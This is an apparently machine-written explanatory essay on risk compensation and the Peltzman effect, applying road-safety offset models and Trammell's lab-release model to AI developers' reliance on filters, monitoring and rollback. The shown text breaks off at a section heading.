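# Risk compensation, the Peltzman effect and AI safety backstops

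## What risk compensation is, and what serves as a backstop for AI

Risk compensation is the tendency of people to take more risk, or less care, once something protects them better. Most research on it concerns roads. A driver with a seat belt and good brakes has less to fear from a crash and may drive faster or pay less attention, which offsets some of the safety the equipment was meant to add. Economists often call this the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman of the University of Chicago, who argued in 1975 that such behaviour had cancelled the benefit of American car safety rules. A similar worry applies to artificial intelligence. AI companies rely partly on measures that limit the damage when a dangerous flaw gets past their tests, and a company that trusts those measures might test less, or release models it would otherwise have kept back.

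Risk compensation also works in reverse, when people take more care because they have less protection. In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, a former student of Peltzman's recalls driving at 65 to 70 miles an hour in the early 1990s when his daughter, aged about seven, asked to undo her seat belt and fetch a book from the luggage behind her. Her parents agreed, and he slowed to 55 and watched the road more closely. By the same reasoning, her fastened belt had led him to drive 10 to 15 miles an hour faster. This anecdote can't show how large the effect is across all drivers, but the father was adjusting to his daughter's protection rather than his own, and companies can likewise adjust to the protection of others.

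The AI example dates from September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. It was also OpenAI's first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company's internal rules label "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at that level can, if it has suitable tools and access, find unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems and without human direction. OpenAI released Astra with stronger protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that these included training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, further measures against misuse, and monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. The protections presumably made Astra safer than it would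 have been without them, but they may also be the reason OpenAI released it to the public at all.

### Measuring the effect

Risk compensation occurs when people take more risk or less care because protection has improved. The Peltzman effect is the narrower case in which people respond this way to a safety rule or device, and their response reduces or cancels its benefit. Peltzman's explanation, in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, is that a regulation forbids people to do what they would otherwise do but does not remove their reasons for wanting to do it. For example, requiring seat belts in cars does not change a driver's reasons for hurrying.

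The size of the effect is the offset, the share of a measure's expected benefit that is lost because behaviour changes:

offset = 1 − (actual reduction in harm ÷ reduction expected if behaviour had stayed the same)

Suppose a country has 100 road deaths a year and engineers expect a new device to bring them down to 80. If deaths fall to 80, the offset is 0. If they fall only to 90, half of the expected benefit is lost and the offset is 0.5, or partial. If they stay at 100, the offset is 1, or full. If they rise to 105, the offset is 1.25 and the device has backfired. People can also become more careful when they get a safety device, which makes the offset negative.

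These figures combine the number of crashes and the deaths per crash, which move in opposite directions. Total deaths are the product of the two. A device that makes each crash 20 per cent less deadly is fully offset only if crashes rise by 25 per cent, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. More crashes after a safety rule are therefore a sign of compensation, but they do not by themselves mean the rule failed. If crashes rose by 10 per cent, deaths would still fall by 12 per cent, an offset of 0.4.

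The size of the offset also depends on whose deaths are counted. If belted drivers crash more often and hit more pedestrians, the offset can be partial for drivers but much higher for all road users combined.

### From railway signals to seat belts

The argument that safety measures make people careless is older than the car. In the 1870s engineers were promoting the block system, which keeps a train out of a stretch of track until the train ahead has left it. Opponents replied that signals make engine drivers careless, because a driver who trusts the signal stops keeping his own lookout. British railway managers had used the same reasoning to justify leaving drivers without shelter from wind and rain, saying that a comfortable man might fall asleep. Many drivers drank to keep going, and their employers had to check that they were sober before they boarded.

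Captain Tyler, who reported on railway safety to Britain's Board of Trade, answered the objection in 1872 and 1873. He granted that staff may trust new equipment too much, but said experience showed that the risk was much greater without it. He also thought that habit worked the other way, because men who run risks every day to do their jobs take them less seriously and are harder to make obey rules. In the terms used above, Tyler accepted that there was some offset but denied that it was anywhere near 1.

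Two other points from that dispute apply well beyond railways. Critics of automatic electric signals predicted that staff would keep relying on them out of habit during a storm, when the electricity was most likely to fail. The English authorities wanted automatic devices to supplement competent signalmen, never to replace them.

The economists Lester Lave and Warren Weber applied the idea to cars in 1970, suggesting in a cost-benefit analysis of safety features that better-protected drivers might choose to go faster. Peltzman tested it on American data five years later and reported that changes in driving had fully offset the expected reduction in deaths, a result researchers have disputed since. In 1982 the Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde went further with risk homeostasis, the claim that people adjust their behaviour until risk returns to a fixed target level. Later work also looked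 at equipment that people choose to buy. Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, stated the prediction as consumers adapting to safer products by becoming less vigilant.

The idea has since appeared in writing about AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from disasters in other industries, briefly cites seat belts as an example of a safety feature that can lead operators to behave more riskily. The paper argues more broadly that developers tend to improve single components, such as a model's accuracy, although safety depends on how people use the whole system. On this view, a better component doesn't guarantee a safer outcome, partly because of risk compensation.

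### Moral hazard and crowding out

Risk compensation is often confused with moral hazard, which means taking risks when someone else bears the losses. A fully insured driver who parks carelessly is an example of moral hazard, but not of risk compensation, because nothing has made the car safer. Risk compensation can also occur without moral hazard, as when a racing driver alone on a track gets better brakes and then brakes later.

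On public roads, risk compensation usually comes with a risk of harm to other people. Steven Peterson, an economist at Virginia Commonwealth University, said in Reason's *Nanny State* (1996): "An airbag allows me to drive more aggressively but not face any more risk." His choice to drive more aggressively because of the airbag is risk compensation. The airbag doesn't protect people in other cars, who face the extra danger he creates. AI developers are in a similar position. A harmful release hurts their reputation and may bring lawsuits, but much of the damage falls on users and on people who never used the model. A developer could therefore take too little care even without a backstop, so carelessness is evidence of risk compensation only if better protection caused it.

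Crowding out means that one party's safety work replaces another's. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this mathematically with two firms. A general-purpose developer first brings a technology to some level of safety, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. The firms share the revenue that safety earns, and each pays a cost that grows with the square of the safety it adds. A regulator may set a minimum safety level for the finished product.

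Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 4 units of revenue, which the developer and the specialist split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each firm gains 2 from one more unit of safety and keeps adding until the next bit costs as much as it brings in, which happens at 1. The product ends up with a safety of 2, and the developer earns 4 − 1 = 3. Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety of at least 1.8. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist will supply all 1.8 itself, because it still makes a profit of 0.36. The developer then earns 3.6 instead of 3, so it stops investing. The rule therefore lowers the product's safety from 2 to 1.8.

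Laufer and colleagues show that this can happen in a wide range of settings, provided that the developer would have invested something without the rule and the specialist still finds it worthwhile to take part. They also find that suitable minimum levels for both firms can avoid the problem. The result is theoretical and uses no observations of real companies. It differs from risk compensation because the developer is responding to another firm's legal duty. A company that shortens its tests because it has built a good monitoring system itself is engaging in risk compensation, since nobody else has taken over the work.

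### How an AI model reaches the public

An AI model of the kind that runs a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text, code or actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides development into stages that often overlap. Developers collect and clean the training data, and can remove material that contains dangerous knowledge at this stage. Pre-training, the first and longest round of training, then uses large amounts of data and computing power. Further rounds, called fine-tuning, adapt the model to particular purposes.

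Safety training is part of that shaping. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. A model can learn this way to refuse to help with an attack. The refusal is a learned tendency of the model itself and can fail when someone words the request cleverly.

Developers then test the model. They measure what it can do, especially in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology, and have people or other programs try to provoke it into bad behaviour, which is called adversarial testing. Some problems appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures and added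 monitoring of the model's whole course of action. Because the model was still in limited internal use, all of this belongs to care before release, which is the work and time a developer puts into finding and removing dangers before it makes a model available.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out who decides on release. An internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay of models.

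A backstop is a measure that limits the harm from a flaw that developers missed despite the care they took before release. The three backstops all operate after release, when the model usually runs on the developer's own computers and users reach it through an app or a programming interface.

An output filter checks each exchange within seconds. It is a separate program, often a classifier (a smaller model trained to sort text into categories), that blocks harmful requests or answers without changing the main model. Monitoring after release covers many users over longer periods. The developer watches how people use the model and how it behaves to detect harm and respond, for example by closing an account. Monitoring overlaps with filtering when it can halt an activity in progress, as with Astra. The last backstop is rollback, in which the developer withdraws the model or an update and restores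 an earlier version. Rollback depends on someone noticing the problem, and it cannot undo harm already done.

None of this works the same way for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot recall the copies or force their owners to run a filter.

AI companies present these measures as layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists training methods as the first layer of defence and monitoring tools as the third, on the grounds that every single technique has limits. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise describes "defense in depth" from research through internal use to public release. If safety training stops 90 per cent of harmful requests and a filter stops 90 per cent of the rest, only 1 per cent get through. But this assumes that the developer puts as much effort into safety training after adding the filter.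 If the filter leads the developer to put in less effort, so that training stops only 70 per cent, 3 per cent get through. That is still far less than the 10 per cent that would get through with the original training and no filter, and the offset is about 0.2.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release and experience with other released models among the sources for its risk assessments. A backstop can therefore improve the tests on the next model, although it can also tempt a developer to shorten them.

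### Less care, or a riskier release

A developer that has gained a backstop can compensate in two ways. It can take less care over the same model, for example by spending fewer weeks on adversarial testing or worrying less about a known weakness. Or it can test as thoroughly as before but release a riskier model, either one that is more capable or one that it offers to many more people. Similarly, a protected driver can pay less attention at the same speed or stay alert and drive faster. The father with the unbelted child changed both his attention and his speed.

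The second form fits the same formula. Suppose that a developer's current model carries a risk of 10 in some unit of expected harm, and that a new filter would halve it to 5. The developer instead uses the filter to release a stronger model, whose risk with the filter in place is 8. Risk falls by 2 instead of 5, so the offset is 0.6. If the stronger model's risk were 12, the offset would be 1.4, even if the developer had tested the model carefully and the filter worked as designed.

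The two forms should be judged differently. Taking less care over the same model saves the developer time and money but gives users little beyond an earlier or cheaper product. A more capable model may benefit users a good deal, much as a faster journey benefits a driver, and people may reasonably accept some additional risk for it. Backstops also have drawbacks for users. Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would hinder some legitimate work on defending computer systems.

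Both forms depend on how much protection the developer believes it has, which may be more or less than it really has. OpenAI expressed such a belief after a 2026 security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Axios quotes the company as saying that tests it ran afterwards indicated the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. OpenAI still paused some of its training and strengthened its controls, so a developer can be confident in a backstop and still become more careful.

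The two forms also leave different evidence. Less care should show up in a company's records as shorter tests or fewer testers, though other pressures can shorten tests as well. Detecting the second form requires knowing which model the developer would have released without the backstop. Company rules answer this only partly. OpenAI's framework forbids the release of a model with high-risk abilities until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the danger, so good safeguards allow the release of a model like Astra that would otherwise be withheld. That is the rule's stated purpose, but the rule doesn't establish how much risk remains after release compared with the risk if the company had kept to weaker models.

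## How protection changes the best choice of care

A backstop can lead a developer to take less care even if the developer isn't reckless. The developer may compare the cost of testing with the harm that testing prevents. Because the backstop would prevent some of that harm anyway, each further week of testing is worth less to the developer. How much it cuts testing depends on how quickly testing removes danger.

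### A developer buying care

Suppose that a new AI model may contain a dangerous flaw. The developer can buy any amount of care before release, written x, at a cost of 1 per unit. The flaw survives with probability e^(−x), where e is about 2.72, so each unit of care removes about 63 per cent of whatever probability was left. A flaw that reaches the public does damage of L = 100, unless a backstop catches it first, which happens in a share r of cases. If the developer bears all the damage itself, it will choose x to make this total as small as possible:

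x + (1 − r) × L × e^(−x)

The x on its own is spending on care, and the rest is expected harm. With this curve, a little more care reduces expected harm at a rate equal to the current expected harm. When expected harm is 3, for example, spending another 0.01 on care prevents about 0.03 of harm. The developer keeps spending until expected harm falls to 1, where the last bit of care costs as much as the harm it prevents. That happens at x = ln((1 − r) × L), where ln is the natural logarithm.

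Without a backstop (r = 0), the developer buys 4.61 units of care and expected harm is 1. A backstop that catches 90 per cent of flaws would reduce expected harm to 0.1 if care stayed at 4.61. But the developer cuts care to 2.30, which brings expected harm back to 1. The offset is 1, so the public is no safer than before. The developer still gains, because its total cost falls from 5.61 to 3.30, entirely from spending less on care.

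The result is worse if the developer is wrong about the backstop. Suppose it believes that the backstop catches 90 per cent of flaws and cuts care to 2.30 units, but the backstop really catches only half. Expected harm is then 5, five times what it was with no backstop, and the developer's total cost rises to 7.30. Had the developer known the true figure, it would have chosen 3.91 units of care and expected harm would have been 1. In this model, therefore, the extra harm comes from the mistaken belief, and a weak backstop does not raise expected harm if the developer rates it correctly.

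Food safety offers a possible example of such misplaced trust. In *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Food Safety Policies*, Nganje, Miljkovic and colleagues (2007) asked 2,552 Americans who regularly ate burgers how they liked them cooked, on a scale where 1 was well done and 3 was rare. The average answer was 1.96. It fell to 1.38 after a warning about a deadly strain of E. coli, then returned to 1.96 after good news about new controls in meat plants. The controls covered slaughter and processing, but meat can pick up bacteria at any point after leaving the plant, so they gave diners little reason to stop cooking it thoroughly. The evidence is weak, though. People reported their preferences, and nobody watched them cook. The rounds were two weeks apart and the good news always came after the warning, so the warning's effect may have worn off.

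### Why the returns to care decide the result

The full offset in the example depends on the curve e^(−x). Suppose instead that the flaw survives with probability 1/(1 + x). The first unit of care halves the probability, but going from nine units to ten reduces it by only about 9 per cent. Without a backstop, the developer chooses 9 units of care and expected harm is 10. Engineers who assume that care will not change predict that a 90 per cent backstop will reduce expected harm to 1. But the developer cuts care to 2.16 units, so expected harm falls only to 3.16. The offset is about 0.24, so most of the predicted reduction remains.

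The results differ because the curves differ in how much danger each cut in care adds. On the curve e^(−x), every unit of care removes the same proportion of the remaining danger, however much care the developer already takes. Each cut therefore raises the danger by the same proportion as the last, and the developer keeps cutting until harm is back where it started. On the curve 1/(1 + x), the first units the developer cuts were removing very little of the remaining danger. Later units remove a third of it or more, so the developer stops cutting while harm is still well below the old level.

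Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, captured this in a single number, the coefficient of diminishing returns. Nganje and colleagues write out the formula. If p is the probability that the danger survives, p′ is the rate at which care changes it, and p″ is the rate at which p′ itself changes, then for a small improvement in protection:

offset = (p′)² ÷ (p × p″)

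This equals 1 for e^(−x) and 1/2 for 1/(1 + x) at every level of care. The value of 1/2 applies to small improvements in protection. The offset on this curve shrinks as protection gets better, which is why it was only 0.24 for a backstop that catches 90 per cent. On a graph of the logarithm of p against care, a straight line means a full offset, a line that flattens out means a partial one, and a line that steepens means the measure backfires. Hause also found that the offset is relatively larger for people who are more averse to risk.

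*The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (Hoy and Polborn, 2014) gives an example of backfiring. A person faces a possible illness that would take away 10 years of healthy life. The chance of falling ill is 1.2 minus the person's level of care. The burden of care, also measured in years of healthy life, is 5 times the square of that level. The best choice is a care level of 1, which leaves a 0.2 chance of illness and an expected loss of 2 years. A new treatment then reduces the loss from the illness to 9 years. The person lowers care slightly, to 0.9, but the chance of illness was so low that this raises it by half, to 0.3. The expected loss rises to 2.7 years, when it would have been 1.8 had care stayed the same, so the offset is 4.5.

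The person in this example is still better off, because the effort saved is worth more than the extra illness. The sum of expected loss and effort spent on care falls from 7 to 6.75. An offset above 1 therefore does not prove that anyone has made a mistake. It means that people have used their protection to gain something other than safety, which is a problem mainly when someone else suffers the extra harm.

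Hoy and Polborn also distinguish protection that makes an accident less damaging from protection that makes it less likely. In their model, reducing the damage always leads people to take less care, while making an accident less likely can lead them to take more care or less. Better brakes may make paying attention more useful, since a driver who spots a hazard early can do more about it. Rumble strips, the ridges that shake a car when it drifts off the road, partly substitute for staying alert and so make rest breaks seem less necessary. An AI backstop mostly resembles protection that limits damage, because it takes effect after a flaw has got past the tests. A tool that helps testers find flaws faster is more like better brakes, and could make an extra week of testing more worthwhile.

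Compensation also stops when there is no care left to cut. On the curve e^(−x), the developer's care reaches zero once the backstop catches 99 per cent of flaws, and expected harm is then still 1. If engineers improve the backstop to 99.9 per cent, expected harm falls to 0.1, because the developer cannot cut care any further. A compulsory minimum of care also limits compensation. If the developer had to take at least 4 units of care, the 90 per cent backstop would reduce expected harm from 1 to 0.18, and the offset would be only about 0.09.

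### Evans's feedback parameter

These calculations show what could happen. To record what did happen on the roads, the traffic safety researcher Leonard Evans used a simpler formula, which he set out in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991):

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × change expected if nobody alters their behaviour

The feedback parameter f is the offset with its sign reversed, so an f of −1 is a full offset and an f above 0 means people have become more careful.

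Evans sorted 24 road-safety findings by their value of f and found cases in every range. Steel beams inside car doors belong close to 0 because most drivers don't know they are there. In one experiment, drivers waited at a junction and pulled out in front of an approaching car. Driving a car that accelerated faster gave them an extra safety margin of 0.50 seconds, but they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, so f was about −0.74. A study of new traffic lights found that they changed the kinds of crashes at a junction but not the total number, so Evans put them at −1.

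Painted pedestrian crossings fell below −1. Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians at 400 marked crossings and 31 at 400 unmarked ones. After allowing for the greater number of people using the marked crossings, pedestrians there were still about twice as likely to be hit. Evans's explanation was that the paint made pedestrians feel secure but did not make drivers approach more carefully. The pedestrians overestimated their protection, like the developer who trusts a backstop to catch 90 per cent of flaws when it catches half.

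Evans wanted the formula to describe a result without explaining it. He objected to the term "risk compensation" because it implies that people are responding to risk, when they may have other reasons for driving faster. He also doubted that drivers weigh costs and benefits as they do in economic models. He pointed out that people leaving work wait for slow lifts and stroll to their cars, so they seem unlikely to start trading a few seconds against a risk of death once they are driving. A survey one August in Kuwait found that 30 per cent of people in cars had no particular destination and were driving to keep cool in the air conditioning. The economic account seems to fit best where small gains matter a great deal, as they do to a racing driver.

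### Wilde's risk homeostasis

Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its target level of risk, the amount of risk people will accept in return for what they gain by taking it. Under this theory, the returns to care make no lasting difference to the accident rate.

Wilde later compared the process to a thermostat, in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011). Road users notice how risky driving seems, compare this with the risk they are willing to accept, and become more or less cautious until the two match. Their behaviour produces the next year's accidents, which affect how risky driving seems. A slow or insensitive thermostat lets the temperature of a house swing up and down, but the average stays at the chosen setting. On this account, a new safety device may disturb the accident rate for a while, but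 the rate will change permanently only if the risk people are willing to accept changes.

People's target level of risk depends on four motives, which are the expected benefits and costs of risky behaviour and those of safe behaviour. For example, a bonus for finishing early makes risk more attractive, while a fine makes it less so. Safety programmes can act on any of the four. Wilde thought that punishment worked poorly and caused resentment, and preferred to reward people for avoiding accidents. He cited a review of more than 120 evaluations of workplace programmes, which found that incentives and recognition generally improved safety more than engineering improvements or disciplinary action. One side effect was that workers failed to report minor injuries.

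Homeostasis differs from the economic account most importantly in predicting that the offset of any device will eventually be 1, unless the device changes what people want. In the economic account, expected harm can fall from 10 to 3.16 and stay there.

Homeostasis also predicts that people will correct their mistakes about risk. When Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, serious accidents fell sharply, although people had expected them to rise. The rates later returned to their earlier trend, which Wilde attributed to drivers finding the roads less dangerous than they had feared. A developer that overrated its backstop would likewise see the extra harm and take more care again. Wilde allowed one exception for people who consistently misjudge a risk in the same direction.

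Wilde also predicted that people would move risk from one activity to another. He imagined a cigarette half as deadly as the usual kind. Smokers would smoke twice as many, fewer would quit and more people would start, so smoking would kill more people in total. But people would cut back on other unhealthy habits they enjoyed less, so deaths from all such habits together would stay about the same.

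Wilde says that people choose their target level of risk by weighing the advantages and disadvantages of safe and risky behaviour. But a safety device changes that balance, because it changes how much safety a person gets for a given sacrifice of time or pleasure. In the care model, this is why the developer settles on less harm when the curve is 1/(1 + x). A defence of homeostasis therefore has to explain why the target would stay the same when the technology changes. Comparing people to a thermostat only assumes that it does.

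Much of the evidence Wilde offered shows that people adapt, which his critics accept, but not that they adapt completely. On Australian two-lane highways, cars went 3.2 kilometres an hour faster for every extra 30 centimetres of lane width. The extra speed offset some of the safety benefit of wider lanes, but we can't tell from this figure how much. In a Finnish comparison that comes closer to showing complete adaptation, researchers put reflector posts along 548 kilometres of randomly chosen road and left 586 kilometres without them. Drivers went faster in the dark where there were posts, and accidents per kilometre did not fall. That is consistent with a full offset for reflector posts, but Wilde's theory requires a full offset for every safety device that doesn't change the level of risk people accept.

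In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes reports support for the theory from a driving simulation in which people could change their behaviour enough to cancel a change in risk. They overcompensated on some behaviours. This shows that strong responses are possible, but for risk to return to a fixed level, as the theory claims, the combined responses must exactly offset the change.

Evans rejected homeostasis. Most of the values of f he collected were not −1, and he thought this alone was enough to dismiss it. He added that the American death rate per mile had been more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, and that some rural main roads were more than nine times as deadly per mile as urban motorways. Wilde answered that distance is the wrong measure, because the theory concerns accidents per hour on the road or per head of population. He claimed that the rate per head had shown no downward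 trend over the century once one allowed for periods of high unemployment. Evans replied that converting miles into hours could not come close to removing such large differences. A steady rate per head would not settle the matter, because deaths per head can also stay level if people drive more as driving gets safer, without anyone having a target level of risk. The economic account allows for that too.

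Evans also complained that the theory had become impossible to test. As contrary evidence built up, he wrote, its defenders stopped predicting accident rates and retreated to the idea that people keep some inner feeling of risk constant. That may be true, but nobody can check it against crash data. These objections count against the claim that every safety measure has an offset of 1, but particular measures still might.

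### A lab choosing how much to release

In the care model, a developer compensates for protection by releasing the same AI model with less testing. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell modelled the other kind of compensation, in which a developer releases something riskier. People outside an AI lab first do an amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses C, which represents how capable its AI is and how widely the lab deploys it. The lab has no safety work of its own to cut, so Trammell's model isolates the effect of outside safety work on what the lab releases.

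The AI either causes a catastrophe that wipes out humanity or turns out to be safe. Humanity survives with probability e^(−C/S), so more capability makes survival less likely and more safety work makes it more likely. The lab values the catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k. Here k is the value of life without the AI, compared with the catastrophe, to the people who run the lab. They choose C to make their expected utility as large as possible:

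e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Increasing C raises the value of survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab stops where the two rates are equal, at C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, the risk isn't worth taking and the lab chooses C = 0.

When k is 0, the people at the lab think life without AI is as bad as extinction. The best choice is C = S, and the probability of survival is e^(−1), or 0.37, however much safety work anyone has done. The offset is 1, which resembles the full offset in the care model. Doubling S lets the lab double C at the same risk, and this lab does so. The full offset doesn't depend on the exact curve. If the probability of survival is 1 − C²/S, a lab with k = 0 always chooses a survival probability of two thirds.

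When k is above 0, people at the lab prefer life without AI to extinction, which Trammell considers the more usual case. Safety work then lowers the probability of survival. With k = 1 and S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1 and the probability of survival is 0.61. If S rises to 10, the lab chooses C = 9 and the probability falls to 0.41. If C had stayed at 1, the probability would have risen to 0.90. The offset, measured on the probability of catastrophe, is about 1.7.

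This happens because a lab with little to gain from AI still has a good deal to lose. At S = 2, half of what the lab would lose in a catastrophe is the value of ordinary life, which restrains it. At S = 10, AI accounts for nine tenths of what is at stake, and the lab behaves much more like one with k = 0. The lab is better off by its own standards, as its expected utility has risen from 1.2 to 4.1.

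When k is below 0, people at the lab consider life without AI worse than extinction, so they release a dangerous system even when S is very small. This is the only case in the basic model in which more safety work makes survival more likely once the lab is releasing AI. With k = −1, the probability of survival rises from 0.22 at S = 2 to 0.33 at S = 10.

All three results assume that the lab can always gain more by increasing C. In practice there is a limit to what any technology can offer at a given time, and more capable systems also cost more to build and run. Suppose that k is still 1 but C cannot go above 5:

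| Safety work, S | C without a limit | Survival | C with a limit of 5 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 5 | 0.43 | 5 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 5 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.39 | 5 | 0.78 |

With the limit, the probability of survival falls until S reaches 6 and then rises. By S = 10 it has returned to 0.61, its value at S = 2, and further safety work raises it above that level. The probability rises because the lab, like the developer that had no care left to cut, can no longer compensate.

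Trammell compares this with the history of flight. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, almost nobody would fly and there would be very few crashes. Early safety improvements made flying common, which increased the total number of crashes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight, because pilots and airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

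In this model, more than full compensation can therefore occur only if the lab prefers life without AI to catastrophe and fear of catastrophe is keeping C well below the level the lab would otherwise choose. Trammell guessed in 2024 that AI labs were not yet holding back much, though he thought this could change. The model leaves out competitors and delay. A lab needs time to build a more capable system, and until it does, new safety work simply reduces the risk.

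The lab's choice also depends on which systems the safety work helps. In the model, an increase in S helps most where C is high, which encourages the lab to raise C. Work that makes a moderately capable system much safer but does little for a stronger one instead gives the lab a reason to stay with the moderate system.

### Mistaken beliefs about safety

So far the lab knows the true risk. Trammell also considers a lab that is always overconfident and acts as if outsiders had done twice as much safety work as they really have. It chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and S = 2, it picks C = 3 and believes the probability of survival is 0.47, but it is actually 0.22. At S = 10 the actual probability falls to 0.15. Overconfidence makes the lab's choices much more dangerous at every level of S, but safety work still backfires when k is above 0, makes no difference when k is 0, and helps when k is below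 0.

A different mistake, misjudging how much each improvement adds, does change the direction. When k = 0, an accurate lab would keep its probability of survival at 0.37 whatever the value of S. If the lab instead believes that safety grows with the square of S, so that doubling the work makes its AI four times as safe, it will choose C = S². Raising S from 1 to 2 then lowers the true probability of survival from 0.37 to 0.14. If the lab believes that safety grows only with the square root of S, it will choose C = √S. Raising S from 1 to 4 then increases the probability of survival from 0.37 to 0.61, because the lab responds to less protection than it has.

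The developer that mistook a 50 per cent backstop for a 90 per cent one made the first of these errors by overestimating a new measure. Trammell concludes that, other things being equal, safety work does more good when people underrate it. He doesn't recommend hiding improvements from the lab, since a lab is unlikely to use an improvement it doesn't know about.

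## Seat belts: the dispute over the size of the effect

Peltzman's 1975 article makes the best-known claim that drivers can cancel the whole benefit of a safety measure. Nobody can observe how many people would have died without the rules he studied, so researchers have argued ever since about how to estimate that number. They gained better evidence when American states began requiring people to wear seat belts, in different years and with different kinds of enforcement. The results suggest an offset well below 1, but they don't rule out a partial offset.

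### Peltzman's projection

In the mid to late 1960s the American government required new cars to have seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbed energy in a crash and a windscreen that resisted penetration. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) also lists a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. Nobody had to wear the belts. As late as 1985, only 19 per cent of Americans wore them, according to Maheshri and Winston's *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (2026).

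Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the equipment, so a year with 50,000 deaths would otherwise have had 60,000. Peltzman thought these studies ignored how drivers respond, so he made his own estimate of deaths without the rules. He projected it from the death rate's past relationship with economic conditions and other influences, such as the number of young drivers. If the engineers were right, actual deaths after the rules came in should have been about a sixth below his projection. They were about the same, and Peltzman concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

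Peltzman found signs that the rules had saved some people inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. The benefit was therefore partly offset for people in cars and virtually all offset for road users as a whole. As Robertson (1977) summarises it in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman's explanation was that drivers choose how intensely to drive. Driving more intensely saves time, which they can use to earn more, but makes a crash more likely. Safety equipment reduces the harm a driver can expect from that risk, but doesn't protect pedestrians.

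Even if Peltzman's figures were right, risk compensation would not account for all of this offset. He also criticised the engineers for ignoring the safety equipment that people would have bought without any rules. If buyers would have chosen half of it anyway, only half of the lives it saved could be attributed to the rules, even if nobody drove differently. In *Regulation and the Wealth of Nations*, Peltzman (2007) described these as two separate ways in which markets undermine regulation: people change their behaviour, and ordinary progress often brings the intended benefits anyway, though more slowly.

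Peltzman made a more cautious claim about drivers in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a longer study published in December 1975. The evidence there was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

### The first replies

Peltzman's conclusion depends on his projection. If the projection was a sixth too low, the rules could have saved every life the engineers expected them to save, and the comparison would still have shown no benefit.

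In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), Joksch rebuilt Peltzman's equations and found them too unstable to give useful predictions. Some of the variables seemed arbitrary, and others were correlated, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Peltzman had also left out important variables. His comparisons between places disagreed on important factors with his analysis of changes over time.

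Robertson objected to how Peltzman had grouped the deaths. Peltzman counted motorcyclists among the victims outside cars, and more motorcyclists will die if more people take up motorcycling, even if car drivers behave as before. Robertson changed the model to allow for the involvement of cars and motorcycles, and removed measures that he thought distorted the results. The revised model indicated that regulation had reduced deaths. He concluded that far fewer people were dying in cars, that pedestrian deaths had not changed, and that there was no evidence of riskier driving in the regulated cars. A few choices about what to include could reverse the answer, so national trends were a weak basis for either man's conclusion.

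Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also studied changes over time, and their findings fell between the two. They found some offsetting behaviour, but the engineering benefits of the equipment appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

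Garbacz later changed his view. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, report that in work from the early 1990s he found that higher belt use was associated with more deaths, and accepted the compensation theory. The other studies they survey have similarly mixed results. In New Jersey, for example, deaths per accident fell after a belt law but the number of accidents rose. Many of these studies looked at one place before and after one law, so a publicity campaign or a change in car design at about the same time could have produced the result.

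In a 2016 interview with Chicago Booth Review, Peltzman called his own study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still thought he had asked a good question. He said his critics accept that people offset safety rules but disagree about how much. He also called it ridiculous to think he opposed seat belts.

In that interview he said that the number of driver deaths had not changed, whereas the article reported that some lives were saved inside cars and more pedestrians died. The article's version is easier to test because it predicts which group's deaths should rise.

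### The test on people outside the car

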